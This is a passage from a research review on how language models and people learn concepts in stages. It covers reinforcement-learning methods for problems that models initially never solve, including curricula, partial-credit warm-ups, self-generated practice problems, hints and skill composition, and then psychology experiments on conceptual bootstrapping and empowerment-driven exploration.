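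Wu and colleagues trained the model on its correct solutions to the harder problems, then applied reinforcement learning. On three competition tests, it scored 0.5 to 2.9 percentage points higher than a model that went straight to reinforcement learning. Without any hints, making 64 attempts per problem instead of 16 added 3.7 to 6.2 points, with the same total number of attempts per training step. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) also found that making more attempts per problem helps with hard problems. With equal compute, 128 attempts per problem steadily reduced the share left unsolved, while eight attempts mostly improved results on a smaller set of problems.

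A stronger model can take the human's place. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) sort problems by how many attempts a model needs to solve them, up to 256. They select ten that it barely solves and ten that are slightly too hard for it, train it on a teacher model's solutions to those 20, and then use reinforcement learning on a wider range of problems. They do this for three rounds, measuring difficulty again each time.

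Across five models and three tests, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases that the untrained models had left unsolved after 256 attempts. But they also failed on 38 cases that the untrained models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved in total.

Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B scored 0% on its first attempts at the 2024 AIME problems, but Wu and colleagues measured 59.2% for a smaller model from the same family. Part of the gain may therefore come from removing obstacles such as a length limit or a formatting problem, rather than from learning new mathematics.

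### Partial credit as a warm-up

Programs offer another intermediate signal because an incomplete program may still pass some of its tests. Sun and colleagues used this signal in their Manufactoria experiments. On the target puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct never wrote a fully correct program in 128 attempts per puzzle, and ordinary training with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress.

The model first received a reward for the fraction of tests that each program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no fully correct programs. Partial credit can be misleading here. For example, a program that accepts every robot passes all the tests where the right answer is to accept, without looking for the colour sequence.

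The researchers then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved every test puzzle. The model may still have earned some reward during the plateau. Each step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 35 correct programs over the 450 steps. The warm-up only had to make success possible, and training with the all-or-nothing reward could then raise the success rate. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes similar jumps in mathematics, where hard problems often stay unsolved for many steps and then quickly become solvable.

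Keeping successful programs and reusing them in later training made the jump happen earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level. The warm-up also failed on a harder family of puzzles. There, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed them all.

Unfinished mathematical solutions have no ready-made tests, but another model can estimate how much progress a solution makes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tried this on problems that a small model mostly failed. The estimates gave a training signal even when all eight answers in a group were wrong, and using them improved the model. Checking final answers still worked better on the hard problems, so the denser signal did not make up for being less accurate.

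### New abilities or better use of old ones

These results bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities. Yang Yue and co-workers argued in 2025 that it mostly doesn't. According to Cai and colleagues, Yue's team found that models trained this way do better than the original models on a single attempt, but that the original models often match or beat them when both get many attempts.

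For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time before training. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and the second never. Pass@1 has risen to 45%, but pass@256 has fallen to 50%. Researchers call this sharpening, because the model concentrates on solutions it could already find and loses some of the rarer ones.

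Several later studies measured this kind of loss. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), ordinary GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems that the untrained model could solve and gained 5.4% that it could not. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that pass@k fell most when training on some problems strongly affected the model's answers to others, which fits the interference explanation. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that training changed the models' output probabilities but not how they represent arithmetic errors internally.

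A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) therefore looked separately at problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable during training. Chance could explain part of this result. A problem with a true success rate of 0.3% has a 46% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and a 54% chance of being solved in the next 256, without any training.

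A second experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the untrained model's level, while training on easier problems could lower it. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also reports that training on hard problems raised pass@128 and training on easy ones lowered it, although long training on hard problems made the model forget how to solve some easy ones. Much of the sharpening may therefore come from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve.

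Large values of k also have a weakness, because lucky guesses count as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. This can make an untrained model seem more capable than it is.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were just beyond what the model could do. Yue's team used standard mathematics and programming tests, which earlier training covers well. Studies that report new abilities often use unfamiliar puzzles, as Sun and colleagues did.

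Another researcher named Qu tested directly whether knowing the parts of a solution is enough to learn the whole. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. The models then had to carry out sequences of two to four operations that included both. Before reinforcement learning, some of them also saw 100 or 300 worked examples of such sequences. The table shows the success rate on single attempts before and after reinforcement learning:

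| Worked examples of sequences | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

All the models in the table could perform each operation separately with near-perfect accuracy. Without worked examples, both Qwen models still failed to learn the sequences, because they never produced a complete sequence that could be rewarded. Gemma had also failed all 64 attempts at every test problem, but it improved. According to its training records, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once, and those successes were enough for it to start learning.

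This experiment is the closest in this section to the problem of concepts that help only in combination. A few examples of how to combine the earlier concepts removed the barrier, which having the concepts alone had not done. Gemma's result also shows why it is hard to settle the dispute with pass@k. Its success rate on new problems rose from undetectable to 48%, which looks like a new ability, but the learning began with solutions the model could already produce on rare occasions.

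A model that has learned separate skills can sometimes combine them without further training. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with separate tasks for features such as moving containers and gravity. It then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features, compared with almost none before training. It still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly.

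## Language models that produce their own intermediate steps

In the previous section, people supplied most of the help that got language models past the zero-reward barrier. They chose the easier graphs, wrote the solutions that POPE uses and designed the tests that gave partial credit. A model that wrote its own easier problems would need less of this help, but it would have to identify which of those problems would help it learn to solve the hard ones.

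### Problems chosen by their effect on a student

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, use the hard problems themselves to make that choice. Their method, SOAR, starts with two copies of the same language model, a teacher and a student. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has three billion weights, and two collections of competition mathematics, MATH and HARP. From each collection they kept only the problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, and reserved half of these for testing. Training repeats these steps:

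1. The teacher writes several sets of 64 problems with answers. It never sees the hard problems.
2. Four copies of the student train on each set for about ten steps of reinforcement learning.
3. The copies try 64 of the hard training problems. The set's reward is the average rise in their success rate.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the teacher more likely to write problems like those in the best sets.
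5. The student normally returns to its earlier state. But if the teacher's average reward over the last three rounds exceeds one percentage point, an improved copy replaces the student. The researchers call this a promotion.

After up to 200 rounds, they collected the problem sets that had led to promotions and trained a fresh student on these and the hard problems. The table shows pass@32 on the hard problems reserved for testing:

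| Training problems | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Hard | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Hard, with four times as many attempts at each | 12.4% | – |
| Hard, plus problems from a self-assessed teacher | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Hard, plus SOAR's promoted problems | 18.9% | 12.3% |
| Hard, plus 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% |
| Hard, plus 6,750 human-written MATH problems | 22.0% | 16.2% |

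Training on SOAR's problems roughly doubled the result of training on hard problems alone for MATH, and came fairly close to training on human-written problems. But single-attempt success stayed low, rising from 0.5% to 1.7% on MATH and from 0.4% to 0.7% on HARP. SOAR also took about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours per run, compared with about 100 for an ordinary training run, so the row with extra attempts does not match SOAR's computation. Longer training on the hard problems alone would probably not have closed the gap, because test results fell late in those runs.

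The self-assessed teacher earned rewards for writing problems that the student solved sometimes but not reliably, whether or not those problems helped the student with the hard ones. One of the three teachers trained this way wrote problems that produced little or no progress on any test. These teachers' problems were also less varied. By a standard measure of diversity, 128 of them covered about 11 distinct ideas, compared with 32 to 35 for SOAR's teachers. Results varied so much between runs that SOAR's average advantage is uncertain, but the evidence that it is more reliable is clearer.

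Only about a third of the promoted problems had correct answers, according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 63% were well posed. The self-assessed teachers gave correct answers 55% of the time, yet their problems helped less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that varied, coherent questions matter more than correct answers at this stage. The comparison does not rule out that the third with correct answers produced most of the benefit.

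SOAR gets its intermediate signal from the student's progress, which limits the kind of problem it can solve. The hard problems were not quite impossible for the untrained model, which solved 7.5% of the MATH test problems when it made 32 new attempts at each. The teacher earns a reward only if a few steps of practice let the student immediately solve more hard problems. If a set of problems only prepares the student for a second set that makes the hard problems solvable, the first set earns nothing, so the teacher also faces a payoff that comes only after several steps.

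No run had more than four promotions, so a promoted student had trained on at most 256 of the teacher's problems. In one HARP run, the teacher moved from word problems about areas and probabilities to equations from algebra and calculus. Teachers trained without promotions wrote less useful problems, so building on an improved student helped. But a fresh student that trained on the pooled problems did about as well as the student that had trained on them in stages (18.9% against 18.1% on MATH), although the fresh student also practised on the hard problems. The student therefore improved with each promotion, but did not necessarily learn a new level of concept each time.

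### Simpler problems and programs with known results

SOAR has to train many students to find out whether a problem is useful. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a signal that takes less compute, the model's agreement with itself. A model without an answer key can try a problem eight times and take the most common answer as correct, but this works badly on hard problems. Qwen3-4B had low confidence on 9,218 of the training problems. On 28% of these, no answer appeared in at least half of its attempts, and on the rest the most common answer was wrong 31% of the time.

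Easier problems might work better because two attempts at them can agree more often. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, the model gets each step right 90% of the time, and any difference in a step changes the final answer. Two attempts then agree at most 0.9^20, or 12%, of the time. For a problem with one such step, the limit is 90%.

The method, STONE, asks the model to write three easier problems related to each hard one. The model tries each of them eight times, and STONE keeps up to two on which at least six attempts agree. A frozen copy of the model then reads their worked solutions, without the final answers, while it scores each word of a student's attempt at the original problem. The student sees only the original problem and learns to match the scores. These are average scores on five mathematics tests:

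| Model and style of reasoning | Before training | Trained with reference solutions | Trained with STONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short | 41.0% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, short | 43.6% | 52.0% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, long | 74.9% | 76.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, long | 76.1% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Despite large gains, both models still scored lower with short reasoning after training than they had with long reasoning before it, so much of the improvement may come from better use of abilities they already had. When Chen and colleagues used the same training settings for both methods, STONE kept its lead over reference solutions for short reasoning, but the two were within about half a point of each other for long reasoning. That is still a good result for a method that uses no answer key.

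Agreement was also a useful check. Claude Opus 5 judged 78% of the easier problems that STONE kept to be well posed and correctly answered, compared with 27% of those it rejected. For the kept problems, the share was still 76% when the model's attempts at the original problem gave no usable majority. But STONE has only one level of intermediate steps, because the model writes all the easier problems before training starts and never writes still easier ones to help with those.

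For computer programs, an interpreter, which runs the code, can supply the right answers. Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, had Qwen3-4B write short programs in the language Lua and predict four times what each would print. If any prediction was wrong, the program went into a pool along with its true output. In each round, a fresh copy of the original model trained on the whole pool, then wrote the next programs. The models took an exam of 2,340 new programs, answering without long reasoning:

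| Source of the training programs | Programs | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.3% |
| Round 1 | 300 | 8.7% |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 900 | 13.8% |
| Rounds 1 to 3 | 2,100 | 16.7% |
| The original model only | 900 | 12.4% |
| The original model only | 2,100 | 14.6% |

The second round added 600 programs and about five points, while the third added 1,200 programs and about three. Each new program in the third round therefore brought less than a third as much improvement. By then, the models could also correctly predict about half of their own programs in all four attempts, so they learned from new programs less often.

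The last row matters most for staged learning. If the improved models had written better training material, three rounds should have beaten one round with the same number of programs. Three rounds scored 2.1 points higher, but the difference could be due to chance, and they also used 57% more training steps. The original model already solved at least 47.3% of the exam with long reasoning, so Schröder describes the gain as better direct prediction. Schröder found no gain when applying the same loop to repairs in code repositories or to a larger model.

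The interpreter gets around the zero-reward barrier because it gives the model the right answer even for programs whose output the model never predicts correctly. Earlier versions that rewarded the model for its own correct predictions hardly improved its exam score. But predicting each program's output was a separate task, and the experiment did not require the model to build several concepts on one another.

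### Long actions hidden inside a trained model

Even with better practice problems, the model still explores one word or action at a time. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for longer actions that a model had already learned from recorded behaviour. They call their method internal reinforcement learning.

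In one of their tasks, an agent moves around a small grid with walls and eight coloured squares. It has to make 12 visits to the colours in a fixed order, and it gets a reward only after the last one. Visiting a wrong colour ends the attempt. The colours form four fixed pairs, A, B, C and D, and the full sequence is A, B, C, D, A, B.

The method has three stages. First, a transformer learns to predict the next move in recordings of expert agents. The recordings contain no rewards or labelled goals. Each recorded task has only three pairs, such as A, C, B. None includes a move from A to B, B to C, C to D or D to A, so every transition between pairs in the final task is new.

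Second, the researchers freeze the transformer and train another network, the metacontroller, to steer it by changing the quantities it computes in its middle layers. A short list of numbers, called a code, determines the change. At each step the metacontroller proposes a code and sets a switch between 0 and 1:

code in use = switch × proposed code + (1 − switch) × previous code

When the switch is near 0, the agent keeps pursuing the same goal, and when it is near 1, the agent changes to another. The metacontroller sees the whole recording, including later moves, and learns codes that help the transformer predict the recorded moves. A penalty limits how much information the codes carry, which favours using one code for a whole stretch of behaviour. After training, the switch moved close to 1 almost exactly when the experts changed goals, although nobody had marked those moments.

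Third, reinforcement learning trains a new policy to choose the codes from past observations alone. The policy chooses again only when the switch opens. If each code led to one of the four pairs, the final task would take six choices, giving 4^6 = 4,096 possible sequences. Sampling single moves from the transformer succeeded only about once in a million attempts.

Kobayashi and colleagues compared the full method with several alternatives, each of which had a million attempts to learn:

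| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Internal reinforcement learning | Reaches a high success rate |
| GRPO on single moves | Fails for lack of successful attempts |
| Internal reinforcement learning, with a new code at every step | Starts with more successes, but does not learn from them |
| Metacontroller and transformer trained together | Success stays near zero |
| CompILE, an earlier method for finding skills in recordings | Success stays near zero |

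The version with a new code at every step did find rewards, but it could not learn which of its many choices had earned them, so long actions helped with learning as well as exploration. When the two networks trained together, the switch usually opened once at the start and never again. Option-critic often fails in much the same way, with one option running for the whole episode. All these results also held for a simulated four-legged robot with a shorter list of colours.

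When the researchers inserted the code for a colour the robot had never sought next in the recordings, its success rate rose only from 10% to 24%. The larger limitation is that the method did not have to discover the skills. The recorded experts already visited all four pairs, so it only had to extract the skills and recombine them. Laplacian options, by contrast, come from the structure of the environment and need no expert. Internal reinforcement learning also has only one level of skill above single moves.

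### Hints as abstractions

An abstraction for a language model can also be a piece of text. In *RLAD*, Qu, Singh and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with POPE's, trained one model to write hints and another to use them. A hint could be a technique, a useful intermediate result or a warning about a common mistake. For a problem about the least common multiple of a set of numbers, one hint was to write each number as a list of prime exponents.

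The hint-writer first learns to imitate hints that a stronger model, o4-mini, wrote by summarising attempted solutions. The researchers kept only hints that improved the success rate and did not give away the answer. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the hint-writer's reward is the solver's success rate when given that hint. The solver gets a reward for a correct answer only when it has a hint, because otherwise it might learn to ignore hints.

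The solver was Qwen3-1.7B. These are its scores on the AIME 2025 competition:

| Training | Without a hint | Average over four hints | Best of four hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 36.3% | 40.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 37.9% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| RLAD | 38.0% | 42.5% | 48.3% |

The scores in the last column are for the best hint, which can be picked only by knowing the correct answers, so the average is the fairer comparison. The average is 4.6 points higher than the score from ordinary reinforcement learning without hints, a difference of between one and two of the competition's 30 problems. Hints lowered the score of the model with ordinary training, which suggests that using them well is a separate skill.

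Hints also made the search more varied. Spreading a fixed number of attempts over many hints solved more problems than making them all without a hint, even at the largest budget tested (87% against 82%). The hints also raised o4-mini's score from 80.4% to 85.8%, so a small model's abstractions can help a stronger one.

But Qu and colleagues point out that the zero-reward barrier also affects the hint-writer, because when the solver always fails, its results don't show which hint was better. They trained the solver on easy and medium problems and reserved the hard ones for testing. RLAD also writes new hints for each problem instead of keeping a library, so later hints do not build on earlier ones.

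### What it takes to combine known skills

Extracted skills and hints are useful for staged problems only if a model can combine them in new ways. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with functions that transform strings of text. Their models first learned each function separately. Reinforcement learning then taught them to apply one function to the result of another, and they could do this with pairs they had not seen and with more than two functions. The ability also carried over to a different task if the models knew the individual skills it required. Training the models to predict the same data word by word produced none of these results.

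Other experiments found that knowing separate skills was not enough for a model to learn to combine them. In *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025), a model that had learned two operations separately but never seen them together scored 0% on the combination, and reinforcement learning did not help. This changed when a modest share of its earlier training examples combined the two. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the same pattern for chains of algebra problems. After seeing worked examples with two parts, a model learned to solve chains of three to five parts, but without those examples it made no progress.

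Qu's experiment with five-digit strings ended the same way for two of three models. Qu explains the disagreement by distinguishing whether a model can perform each skill from whether it ever produces a complete solution within the number of attempts available. A model that has the skills but never combines them needs worked examples, easier combinations or rewards for intermediate steps. This distinction explains the failures well. It would also explain the success of Yuan and colleagues' models if those models occasionally combined functions before training, perhaps because ordinary text and code contain many nested operations.

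Simple examples of combination seem to be the most useful. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed one way of passing intermediate results between steps from a model's training data, then added back some examples that used it. Short combinations restored performance on unseen chains of three and four steps better than long ones did. *Composition-RL* (2026) applies a similar idea to ordinary mathematics problems, joining pairs so that the answer to one appears in the question of the other. Training a model with four billion weights on these pairs raised its success rate on chains of three problems from 40% to 69%.

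*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) showed that the shape of a combination also affects how models learn it. The models were trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before lopsided ones such as a − (b × (c + d)), and kept making mistakes on expressions whose nesting deepened towards the right. They did learn to use more numbers and new shapes, so they had not just memorised solutions.

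These combinations only partly test staged learning, because even a chain of five operations can consist entirely of skills the model had at the start. To build a concept in stages, the model would have to turn one combination into a new skill, use that skill in another combination, and so on. The gain from two-part to three-part chains is evidence for one such step, although the model may have learned only to carry an answer forward. *Composition-RL* also rewards the two-part chains directly, so learning the first step does not depend on a later payoff.

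### The exploration people had already done

The main objection to all this evidence is that people did the difficult exploration before training began. Textbooks and papers include concepts that proved useful, some of them only after people had built on them, and leave out most of those that led nowhere. A model trained on these texts gets the intermediate signal along with the concepts, because people have already chosen which concepts to keep.

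The example with four concepts took 100 million tries without a signal for partial progress. If human text made the model think of each right concept one time in three instead of one in 100, it would need only 3^4 = 81 tries. If the text lacked one of the concepts, the number would rise to 27 × 100 = 2,700, and if it lacked two, to 9 × 10,000 = 90,000. Success on problems whose concepts are all in the text is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve problems that need several new ones.

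Several results support the objection. The experts in Kobayashi and colleagues' recordings had already mastered every subgoal, and RLAD's first hints came from a stronger model. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that the proof of a major open problem might already be latent in the mathematical literature, and that a teacher like SOAR's could retrieve the lemmas leading to it. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. After reinforcement learning, models in *OMEGA* (2025) often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills, but they usually failed when a problem needed two of them and scored near zero when it needed a new strategy.

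The reply is that a model can recombine what people have found into something that was not in the data. This is hard to establish with ordinary language models, because nobody can check everything they have read. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) avoids this problem by using an artificial language. A model learns from scratch by reading chains of elementary rules, each of which replaces one symbol with a string or a string with one symbol. Because the rules are known, researchers can check whether any step the model later takes is an elementary rule, a valid shortcut or an error. The shortcuts they studied did not appear in the original training data.

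*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026) used the same kind of language and rewarded only correct final answers. The trained model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Training only on the model's own successful solutions helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. Solving new problems is stronger evidence for recombination than a gain on a standard mathematics test, where the solution might have been in the training text. Kobayashi and colleagues' agent gives similar evidence, since its successful route consisted entirely of new transitions between familiar goals.

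Recombining known elements can also, in principle, produce a very wide range of results. Every computer program is a combination of a small set of instructions, and DreamCoder built its sorting program out of basic functions. A model whose data contains the right elements could therefore eventually find almost anything built from them, but how long the search would take remains an open question. In the artificial language, the original model occasionally solved the new problems, so reinforcement learning had some successes to start from. A model missing two consecutive concepts would start much further from a solution, and something would still have to make it keep the first concept until it found the second.

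## Experiments on how people learn concepts in stages

The concepts in human text came from people who first had to develop them. Psychologists can observe a small part of that process by giving people unfamiliar rules, shapes or objects and recording which ones they keep and build on.

### The same six examples in a different order

Conceptual bootstrapping means building a complex concept out of simpler ones learned earlier. Zhao, Bramley and Lucas (2022), in *Powering up causal generalization*, tested it on 165 people, in work that later appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Participants watched a "magic egg" with stripes and spots run into a stick made of segments, which changed the stick's length. They had to work out the rule:

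new length = stripes × old length − spots

An egg with two stripes and one spot, for example, turns a three-segment stick into a five-segment stick. Each participant saw six examples in two batches of three. After each batch, they wrote down their best guess at the rule and predicted the result for eight new pairs of egg and stick. The examples stayed on the screen until the end.

| Group | First batch | Second batch | Stated the full rule | Correct final predictions |
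|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple first | Stripes vary, no spots | Stripes and spots vary | 39.3% | 46.9% |
| Simple first, then ambiguous | Stripes vary, no spots | Spots vary, always one stripe | 29.6% | 49.1% |
| Complex first | Stripes and spots vary | Stripes vary, no spots | 0% | 33.0% |

The simple-first and complex-first groups could see the same six examples when they gave their final answers, so the difference comes from the order of the examples. Judging from the percentages, 22 of the 56 people in the simple-first group found the full rule, and all 22 had already found the multiplication after the first batch.

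The order of the examples provided an intermediate signal because multiplication alone explains the first three perfectly. Participants therefore had a reason to keep that idea before they needed subtraction. The easy tasks in DreamCoder's training set serve the same purpose, and researchers chose those tasks, just as they chose the order of the examples. The full rule has only two levels, and participants already knew how to multiply and subtract.

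In the ambiguous group, the second batch fits two rules equally well, because with one stripe, subtracting the spots before or after multiplying gives the same result. Many people in this group still gave the intended rule, which leaves the multiplication they had already learned unchanged.

### Storing a concept after one success

Zhao and colleagues explain these results with a model that searches only short programs, made of operations such as counting stripes or multiplying. When a program explains the examples, the model stores it as a building block for later programs, as DreamCoder does with its library functions. DreamCoder's compression rule adds a concept only if it appears in at least two solutions, while this model keeps any program that has worked once.

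The researchers compared the model with storage to two models that store nothing. One searched only short programs and could not build on the first batch. The other searched longer programs and did too well in the complex-first group, because it could find the full rule directly from all six examples. The model with storage matched people's predictions best overall.

In a follow-up, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley swapped the roles of stripes and spots and found the same main results (*Bootstrapping compositional generalization with cache-and-reuse*). Practice alone probably does not explain such benefits. In *Bootstrapping in Geometric Puzzle Solving*, He, Zhao and Bramley found that people trained on puzzles whose best solutions shared a sequence of actions did better than people trained on equally hard puzzles without a shared sequence.

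### How an early guess can become a trap

About 82% of the complex-first group came up with complicated rules after their first batch, some involving the positions of the spots. In *Constructing Deep Concepts through Shallow Search*, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley call this a learning trap, in which an unsuitable early concept is hard to give up and interferes with later learning.

After seeing the easy examples, 42% of the complex-first group found the multiplication, compared with about 51% of the people who saw those examples first. This is weak evidence for the trap, because with groups of this size the gap could be due to chance.

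Those 42% were 23 people. They now had the missing concept and could still see the harder examples, but none of them went on to state the full rule. In the simple-first group, about three quarters of those who found the multiplication went on to state it. The experiment does not show whether the 23 were attached to their first guess or just did not look back at the earlier examples. Some people in the complex-first group probably did look back, since the follow-up study found that a model that sometimes reprocesses the first batch after the second fits people's behavior better than one that never does.

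Keeping a concept is therefore not enough if the learner never applies it to old problems. Storing a wrong concept also makes later guesses worse, because they start from it.

### Saving a pattern before it is needed again

*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* studies how people decide what to keep, a decision that participants in the experiments with eggs and sticks didn't have to make. In its Pattern Builder Task, participants reproduce black-and-white patterns on a 10 × 10 grid, starting from six basic shapes and seven operations, such as adding two shapes together or reflecting one. They can save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" and use it in any later puzzle, including to build more helpers.

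The researchers recruited 30 people for each of two experiments. In one, the 14 targets form a sequence in which each extends an earlier one. In the other, the 16 targets come in four groups of four. The targets in each group share a hidden part, but none is a convenient starting point for another.

Suppose the hidden part takes three operations to build. Three of the four targets need one more operation each, and the other needs two. Building all four from scratch takes 4 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 17 operations. Someone who keeps the hidden part while building the first target needs only 4 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 8. All nine operations saved are on the later targets, so keeping the part doesn't help with the first one.

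The study compares three principles for choosing helpers:

- Retrospective compression, as in DreamCoder, keeps the pieces that would have shortened past solutions the most.
- Inductive bias keeps pieces that look natural or regular. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to represent this principle, both with and without a record of earlier targets.
- Prospective compression keeps the pieces expected to shorten future solutions as well.

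The researchers scored each set of helpers by how much it would shorten the solutions to all the targets in the series, including those still to come. The ideal set was the one that someone who knew the later targets would choose from those available at that point.

| Who or what chose the helpers | Targets that extend earlier ones | Groups with a hidden shared part |
|---|---|---|
| People | Close to ideal | Close to ideal |
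| Retrospective compression | Close to ideal | Worse than people |
| GPT-5.2 | Worse than people | Worse than people |

A simpler search without helpers ran out of computation at the seventh target in one experiment and the ninth in the other. Another simpler method, which saved only finished patterns, handled the sequence but failed from the ninth target onwards in the grouped experiment, where a finished pattern helps little with the next one.

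People coped much better with the change of structure. They completed 92% of the targets in the sequence and 82% in the groups. The targets they built correctly took them about four steps on average, whereas the same patterns needed about nine operations without helpers. In the sequence, the number of operations needed without helpers grew by almost one per target, while people's own step counts stayed roughly flat. This is good evidence that people can keep building on the helpers they had saved as they work through many puzzles, although each finished target earned a point immediately.

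The evidence that people look ahead is less direct. The researchers did not build a model of prospective compression, so they infer that people use it from the failure of the alternatives they tested. They tested inductive bias with only one language model, GPT-5.2, and people might prefer compact, recognisable parts for reasons that model does not capture. The human score also comes from the helpers that participants saved most often, which averages out individual mistakes, so a typical person's library may have been worse than the group's.

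People might also save many things and find out later which are useful. In an earlier puzzle study, *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (Zhao, Sansone and colleagues, 2026), participants created many helpers at first and became more selective with experience. That strategy works when saving carries little or no penalty, as in the Pattern Builder, where participants lost no points for helpers. It would work less well for a learner with thousands of candidates, as the lemma and skill libraries described earlier showed.

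People do save a helper before they benefit from saving it, but the benefit comes soon. The hidden part was already useful for building the current target, and it became useful again on the next one. Nobody had to keep a helper through several puzzles where it wasn't useful.

### Choosing elements that open up others

The popular online game Little Alchemy 2 provides a much larger record of what people do without an assigned goal. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements in pairs to make new ones, up to 720 in all. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed 4.69 million attempts by 29,493 players, who received no payment or other outside reward.

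The study tests whether players seek empowerment, defined here as the number of new elements an element can help make. Combining life with clay makes a human, which leads to 83 other elements, while combining life with space makes an alien, which leads only to a UFO. A player who cares only about making something new should like both combinations equally, but one who seeks empowerment should prefer to make the human.

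Players cannot see these numbers in advance, so Brändle and colleagues estimated what players might expect. They trained neural networks on part of the game's list of combinations, using word meanings learned from Wikipedia, and had the networks predict the results of unseen combinations. They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead.

A mixture of empowerment (weight 0.38) and a preference for elements the player had rarely used (weight 0.22) described the choices best. The second strategy is similar to the novelty bonuses for machines. Players were also more likely to continue after making an empowering element, whereas recent success by itself made them slightly more likely to stop.

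The most serious rival explanation is that players just look for combinations that will work. A failed combination can't lead anywhere, so seeking success and seeking empowerment often lead to the same choice. To separate them, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failed choices only with other failures. Empowerment still predicted the choices, but its weight was only 0.08. This weight is not strictly comparable with the one in the main result, because this analysis used the game's true list of combinations instead of the networks' estimates. Even so, the preference for empowerment is probably real but considerably weaker than the main result suggests. The researchers also say that other strategies, such as trying to make a particular object, might explain the same data.

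Other work supports this kind of preference. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* cites a study by Melnikoff and colleagues in which adults maximised empowerment, and one by Yiu and colleagues in which children and adults used empowerment as a clue to what causes what.

*What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from objects to a person's own picture of a problem. In its experiment, 70 people investigated how a set of flasks affected one another and chose at each step whether to see coarse, medium or fine measurements. Fine measurements were noisier, and medium ones were detailed enough for the goals that followed. The share of medium choices rose from 35% to 46% over four tasks. People's choices were better predicted by how far each level would expand what they could later model and plan than by how much information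 they would gain. However, medium was the best level throughout the human experiment, so the results do not show whether people would have switched if another level had been more useful.

Empowerment could help with staged concepts because it scores an element by what it leads to. But the version in Brändle and colleagues' study counts only direct results. Suppose element X is useful only for making Y, Y is useful only for making Z, and Z leads to 83 other elements. X then scores 1, the same as the alien, so a player guided by this measure would have no reason to prefer X to the alien. The game also shows every new element as soon as the player makes it, so progress is visible at each step.

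### What participants already knew

Brändle and colleagues tested how much players relied on familiar meanings by building two versions of a smaller alchemy game with identical rules. One kept the usual names and pictures, while the other scrambled the pictures and used invented names such as "Flut" and "Nank". About 100 people played each version, and this time they were paid for making new elements. Players made 89 elements on average in the familiar version and 28 in the scrambled one. Empowerment predicted choices in the familiar version, with a weight of 0.30, but there was no sign that it did in the scrambled version.

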